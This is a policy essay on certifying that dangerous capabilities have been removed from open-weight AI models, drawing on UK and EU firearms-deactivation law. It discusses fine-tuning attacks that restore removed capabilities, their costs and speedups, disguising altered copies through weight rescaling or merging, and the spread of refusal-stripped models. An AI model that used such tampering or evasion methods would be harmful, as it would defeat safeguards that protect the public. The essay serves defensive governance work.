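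Evaluators need oversight too, because a malicious one could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and an honest one who works for several companies could carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, including temporary accounts, records of every file an evaluator opens, and supervised rooms for the most sensitive documents. When evaluators certify removal, these precautions would have to cover any model whose dangerous capabilities they restored during testing.

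### When the developer is in another country

A certificate has force only where a government, hosting site or buyer requires one. A requirement that bound only American developers would miss the strongest downloadable models, which are Chinese. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that China's rules on generative AI applied to both open and closed models, but dealt mainly with matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected dangerous behaviour.

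The AI Act reaches somewhat further, because it covers foreign companies that put models on the EU market. The Office could fine a Chinese developer that does business in Europe, and a law could stop cloud companies and large hosting sites from offering uncertified models. Most companies would probably comply, but someone planning an attack could download the same file from a site elsewhere or get it over a file-sharing network. Such a law would give developers a commercial reason to seek a certificate, but it wouldn't keep uncertified weights out of Europe.

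International agreement is at an early stage. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Because the United States and China produce most of the leading models, the Call cannot supply a common certificate without them, though its signatories could agree on a common test.

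Governments would also need a way to decide whose certificates to trust. The EU faced this problem with guns deactivated under older national rules. Its revised directive let governments submit those rules so that the European Commission could decide whether they were as secure as the European standard. The Netherlands and Britain submitted theirs, and national experts assessed them. Something similar could work for model certificates. Each country's laboratories could test the same sample models before their governments recognised each other's results. Chinese laboratories could take part without their government giving foreign inspectors any power over Chinese companies.

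### The case against making it compulsory

The most common worry is cost. A small company or university may have no lawyers or security specialists, and a month's delay could use up much of its funding. Computing would add little to the cost of training a large model from scratch. For the model with 32 billion active parameters, forty long fine-tuning attacks would add less than half of one per cent. Expert labour and secure facilities would add much more, but a regulator could pay for them from a levy on the largest developers. It could also exempt models that a cheap capability test shows are too weak to be dangerous.

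The burden would be far heavier for the thousands of people who adapt existing models, often for a few hundred dollars. Requiring a full tamper test from each of them would end most of this work. A rule would have to distinguish someone who teaches a certified model to write legal letters from someone who trains it on virology papers, and that will sometimes be hard.

Critics also fear that established companies would capture the process. Companies that sell access to closed models would profit if their free competitors needed an expensive certificate, and they employ many of the people who know enough to write the test. The history of the American order only partly supports this fear. Industry officials pressed for changes, but the one BGR reports was a shorter review of their own models. If POLITICO's sources are right, the government then exempted open models altogether. So far the industry's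 influence seems to have made the rules lighter, though companies might lobby differently once a certificate could keep competitors out. Publishing the standard and giving academics and open-model developers a part in writing it would make it harder for established companies to use it against competitors.

Political control is a more serious danger. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the scheme was officially voluntary. A government that could also refuse certificates might favour its friends, or block a model for commercial reasons and call it a safety decision. If the benchmark were secret, the developer would have little chance of proving otherwise. A compulsory scheme would therefore need published criteria, written reasons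 for each refusal and a right of appeal to a court, with cleared judges or experts to examine evidence too hazardous to publish.

A voluntary certificate would avoid most of these problems. Careful developers would seek one, and hospitals, banks and governments might insist on it when they bought software. But a developer that expected to fail could publish without one, and attackers would choose its model. Requiring certification is easiest to defend for the few models that exceed a fixed threshold of dangerous capability, because one uncertified release at that level could defeat the purpose of all the certificates.

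## How long should a certificate last, and what should void it?

A British deactivation certificate for a gun has no expiry date. The Home Office tightened its deactivation standard in 1995 and again in 2010, but existing certificates remained valid. A collector whose rifle met the 1989 standard could keep it as before, even though the Home Office had reviewed that standard because of concerns that criminals were using restored guns.

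The European Commission compromised in its regulation of December 2015. It exempted guns deactivated before the rules began to apply on 8 April 2016, but only until someone put them on the market or moved them to another member state. The owner then had to bring the gun up to the new standard. Britain has kept a version of this rule. According to the Home Office's *Firearms licensing* (2025), a proof house can still recertify an older gun with a certificate valid only in the UK, but the owner must upgrade the gun before selling or exporting it.

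### The cost of upgrading old guns

The Law Commission thought that retroactive standards would be expensive and hard to enforce, but EU law superseded its advice. The Commission's evidence on cost came from the trade body, the Deactivated Weapon Association, which estimated that upgrading would take an average of £400 off the value of each of the roughly 85,000 guns deactivated before the 1995 standard. That comes to £34 million, on top of what owners would pay for the gunsmith's work and the proof house's inspection. As an example of what collectors would lose, the association said that an MP40, a German submachine gun from the Second World War, had cost about £450 in the early 1990s. By 2015, one deactivated to the old standard cost about £3,750.

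The Law Commission could not verify these figures, and the association's members had a financial interest in avoiding upgrades. The eightfold price rise fits with buyers preferring the looser standard, since general inflation would not have doubled the price. But wartime relics may have become more valuable anyway. The price of an MP40 deactivated to a later standard would help separate the two effects, but the Law Commission does not give it.

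Collectors had a reason to prefer guns deactivated to older standards, since the newer European method stopped them from taking a gun apart. Jongleux and Florquin found in 2020 that the stricter standard had created a black market in these older guns, made deactivation more expensive, and made unwanted live guns more likely to stay at home. The EU's compromise helps explain the black market, because an owner who sells lawfully has to pay for an upgrade that makes the gun less valuable, while one who sells secretly gets the full price.

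These findings come from interviews, and nobody counted the live guns still kept at home. The same experts mostly said that deactivated guns had become uncommon in police seizures, so the stricter standard may well have been worth its side effects.

Stricter rules for models could also be costly for people who relied on the old ones. A company that built hospital software on a certified model might have to replace the model and test everything again. A regulator could copy the EU's compromise and let existing users continue but require anyone who distributes the model to have a current certificate. But a developer can't upgrade the copies people already have, as a gunsmith can upgrade an old gun. The developer can only publish a new file and hope people switch to it. Anyone who prefers the old file can keep it and pass on perfect copies.

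### Tampering and intention

Under section 8 of the 1988 Act, a court presumes that a marked and certified gun is no longer a firearm. The Law Commission noticed that an owner could rely on this presumption even when there was clear evidence that someone had tried to restore the gun. An attempted restoration invalidated the deactivation under the latest Home Office specifications, but not under the law. The Law Commission recommended that any modification made "with the intention of making it capable of discharging a projectile" should end the gun's status as a deactivated firearm.

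Prosecutors, judges and the police ballistics service agreed. The main dispute was over how to prove intention. The Countryside Alliance, which campaigns on rural issues, pointed out that owners clean, repair and restore deactivated guns without meaning to fire them. It wanted courts to require physical evidence of an attempt as well as evidence of its purpose. The Deactivated Weapon Association wanted the rule to focus on the parts the gunsmith had disabled. The Deactivated Gun Collectors' Association feared that the law would blur the difference between a criminal and someone who "fiddles" with a gun out of idle curiosity.

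The Law Commission accepted that purpose might be hard to establish, but said the prosecution would have to prove it. Losing the certified status would not in itself be a crime. The owner would be guilty of unlawful possession only if the gun could also fire.

Neither section 8 nor section 8A contains this rule. Parliament created a separate offence of possessing an article intending to use it to convert an imitation firearm, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Home Office's *Guide on firearms licensing law* treats a deactivated gun as an imitation, so the offence probably covers someone who gathers tools to restore one. The offence does not affect the gun's certificate.

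Intention would be a poor test of whether a certificate still applies to a model. Nobody can tell from a model's weights why someone changed them, and a model whose dangerous capabilities a virologist restored for research is as dangerous in the wrong hands as one that a terrorist restored. It would be better to adapt the trade body's suggestion, so that a certificate covering biological weapons could lapse for any copy that someone had trained on virology, whatever the reason. A court could still consider the person's purpose when deciding on a punishment.

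### Which copies does the certificate cover?

A certifier can identify a model by its hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so a user can quickly check whether a download is the certified file. But if the certificate covered only that file, most users would be running uncertified models, since they usually compress a model first. The certifier could compress the model in the common ways itself, test those versions and list their hashes too. It could not do the same for every fine-tuned or merged version that people might make later.

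Some fine-tuned versions could inherit part of the original's certificate. Suppose that a certificate promises that a model withstands at least *B* training updates of any kind in a stated family of attacks. Someone then fine-tunes the model with *b* updates of a kind that the family includes. If an attacker could restore the new version in fewer than *B* − *b* further updates, the two rounds of training together would have restored the original in fewer than *B*. That would contradict the certificate. So the new version must withstand at least

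*B* − *b* updates,

provided that the family of attacks includes the two rounds combined.

For example, a law firm might take a model certified to withstand 10,000 updates and use 500 to teach it to write legal letters. The firm's version would still withstand at least 9,500, so the firm would not need to pay for a tamper test. Someone who used 9,000 updates would have a guarantee of only 1,000, even if the training was harmless. People would have to record a running total, because ten successive users who each made 1,000 updates would exhaust the guarantee.

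The arithmetic is only as reliable as the original certificate, which is based on failed attacks rather than proof. It also doesn't cover merging, which can bring in the results of long training on another model. A merged model would need its own test.

### How the EU treats people who modify models

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) says that a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as the original training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

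The European Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. Anyone whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties for such models. For ordinary models, they have to document only the changes and the new training data.

This threshold would miss almost any attempt to restore a removed capability. The longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as their original training, so it would have had to be 600 times as long to reach the threshold. The attacks that undid some unlearning methods within 16 steps were far smaller. The European Commission says few modifications currently meet the threshold, and that it may change its approach.

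A small modification that restored a weapons capability might still count as a significant change in systemic risk, since the computing threshold is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as crossing the one-third threshold. A reader would reasonably conclude that a short fine-tuning run created no duties. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

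More guidance is coming, though it may not close this gap. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office says in a newer set of answers that duties may shift with the degree of modification and who controls the resulting system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the office was also preparing guidelines on "substantial modification", but these concern high-risk AI systems, such as a finished product that uses a model.

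It would make sense for a removal certificate to require a new test when someone trains the model on the removed subject, merges in another model or uses up most of the certified margin. The amount of computing power used is the wrong trigger on its own, because a company might use a great deal of it to improve a model's Portuguese, while someone else might restore dangerous biological knowledge in an afternoon.

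### Expiry dates and the margin set in advance

A certificate for open weights could expire after, say, two years. The model would then have to pass a test against the latest attacks for the developer to keep advertising it as certified. Hosting sites and business customers could insist on a current certificate. This would stop people from relying on a result that newer methods had disproved, but if the model failed its second test, everyone who had downloaded it would still have it.

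The first test therefore has to allow for attacks becoming cheaper. Suppose that a regulator wants restoration to cost at least $1 million in computing power for the next five years. If each dollar continues to buy 49 per cent more computing power every year, as Epoch AI estimated for recent AI chips, the model must withstand an attack today that costs

$1 million × 1.49⁵ ≈ $7.3 million.

This leaves no margin for a new discovery. Rescaling the weights made one attack on a tiny model eleven times faster, and allowing for one more discovery of that size would raise the requirement to about $81 million. That is about ten times the estimated $8 million in computing it takes to train a model with 32 billion active parameters from scratch. The extra resistance would have some value, since a shortcut for restoring a model may not help anyone train a new model. But a certifier could hardly spend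 ten times the cost of a model on trying to break it, so it could not confirm that the margin existed.

Five years may also be the wrong period. The margin needs to last until the same ability is freely available elsewhere, which could take only months at the current pace of open models. But if certification worked, other developers would remove the ability too, and the first model would have to resist attack for much longer. A regulator could not know which case to expect, so it would be safer to assume the longer period for the most dangerous capabilities.

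### Reporting that a removal has failed

Anyone who restores a removed capability to a certified model should have to report it, but Britain's experience with deactivated guns shows how such a duty can become useless. Under regulations made in 2019, owners had to notify the Home Office when they transferred a deactivated gun for more than 14 days, and in many cases when they possessed one, or risk a fine of up to £200. The shooting association BASC reports that the duty ended on 4 March 2026, though it continues in Northern Ireland.

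The Home Office's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) justifies ending the duty on the grounds that the police did not see or use the information, so it had no value for law enforcement. Ending the duty would also save half of one official's time, or about £22,300 a year. The Home Office also argued that deactivated guns posed no risk because nobody could ever restore them. That claim is too sweeping for guns that meet only the 1989 standard, but the duty had hardly covered those. Owners did not have to report possessing a gun deactivated before 8 April 2016, and they had to upgrade it before a transfer, so the register mostly recorded the guns that were hardest to restore.

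When someone reports a successful attack on a certified model, the certifier should have a deadline, perhaps two weeks, to repeat it. If the attack works, the certifier would suspend the certificate and warn hosting sites and known users. It should then try the attack on every other model whose developer used the same removal method. This last step could do the most good, because some of those developers might not have published their weights yet.

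The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes a confidential system for doing so. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure, so restoring a capability in a laboratory would not count. The duty also falls on the provider, who may never hear of the experiment. A certification scheme would need to accept confidential reports from anyone, and perhaps pay for those it could confirm, because a developer has little reason to look for evidence that would void its certificate.

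### What repositories and hosting companies can do

Many people who alter models publish the results openly. In May 2026 the public repository Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models stripped of their refusals by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. These figures show how many altered versions a certifier might have to track, although some may be near-duplicates. They are not evidence that people were restoring removed capabilities, since the alteration was the removal of refusals.

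The European Commission's guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model, not the repository that hosts it, as the provider. A certification law would therefore have to give repositories separate duties. The easiest duties would be to check each upload's hash, show whether the model has a current certificate, and remove exact copies of any model whose certificate the certifier has withdrawn.

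An altered copy has a new hash, so the repository would have to recognise it in another way. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a program could often match a copy to its original by comparing their weights. Someone who wanted to hide the connection could rescale the weights or merge in another model. The repository could also test altered versions of certified models on proxy questions about the removed subject, starting with the most downloaded versions, and send any with suspicious scores to the certifier.

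Repositories could also ask people to identify themselves before downloading the most capable models. The guidelines allow a developer to verify users without losing the Act's open-source exemptions, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country. The repository could then send a recall notice to everyone who had downloaded a model. Most businesses would probably act on it, but people who got the file from a friend would never receive it.

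Removing altered models can harm legitimate users. People told NPR that security researchers use models without refusals, and that the police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The developer of one tool for removing refusals objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and is working to keep his tool available if the big sites take such models down. A repository could reduce the harm by restricting only models that had regained a capability certified as removed, and giving vetted researchers access to those.

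For the largest models, the companies that provide the hardware may have more influence than the repositories. A company that runs a model for its customers knows which model it is serving and could stop within hours of a withdrawal. A company that only rents out chips generally doesn't know what its customers run on them. It would have to inspect their files to enforce a withdrawal, and customers with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, would have good reason to refuse.
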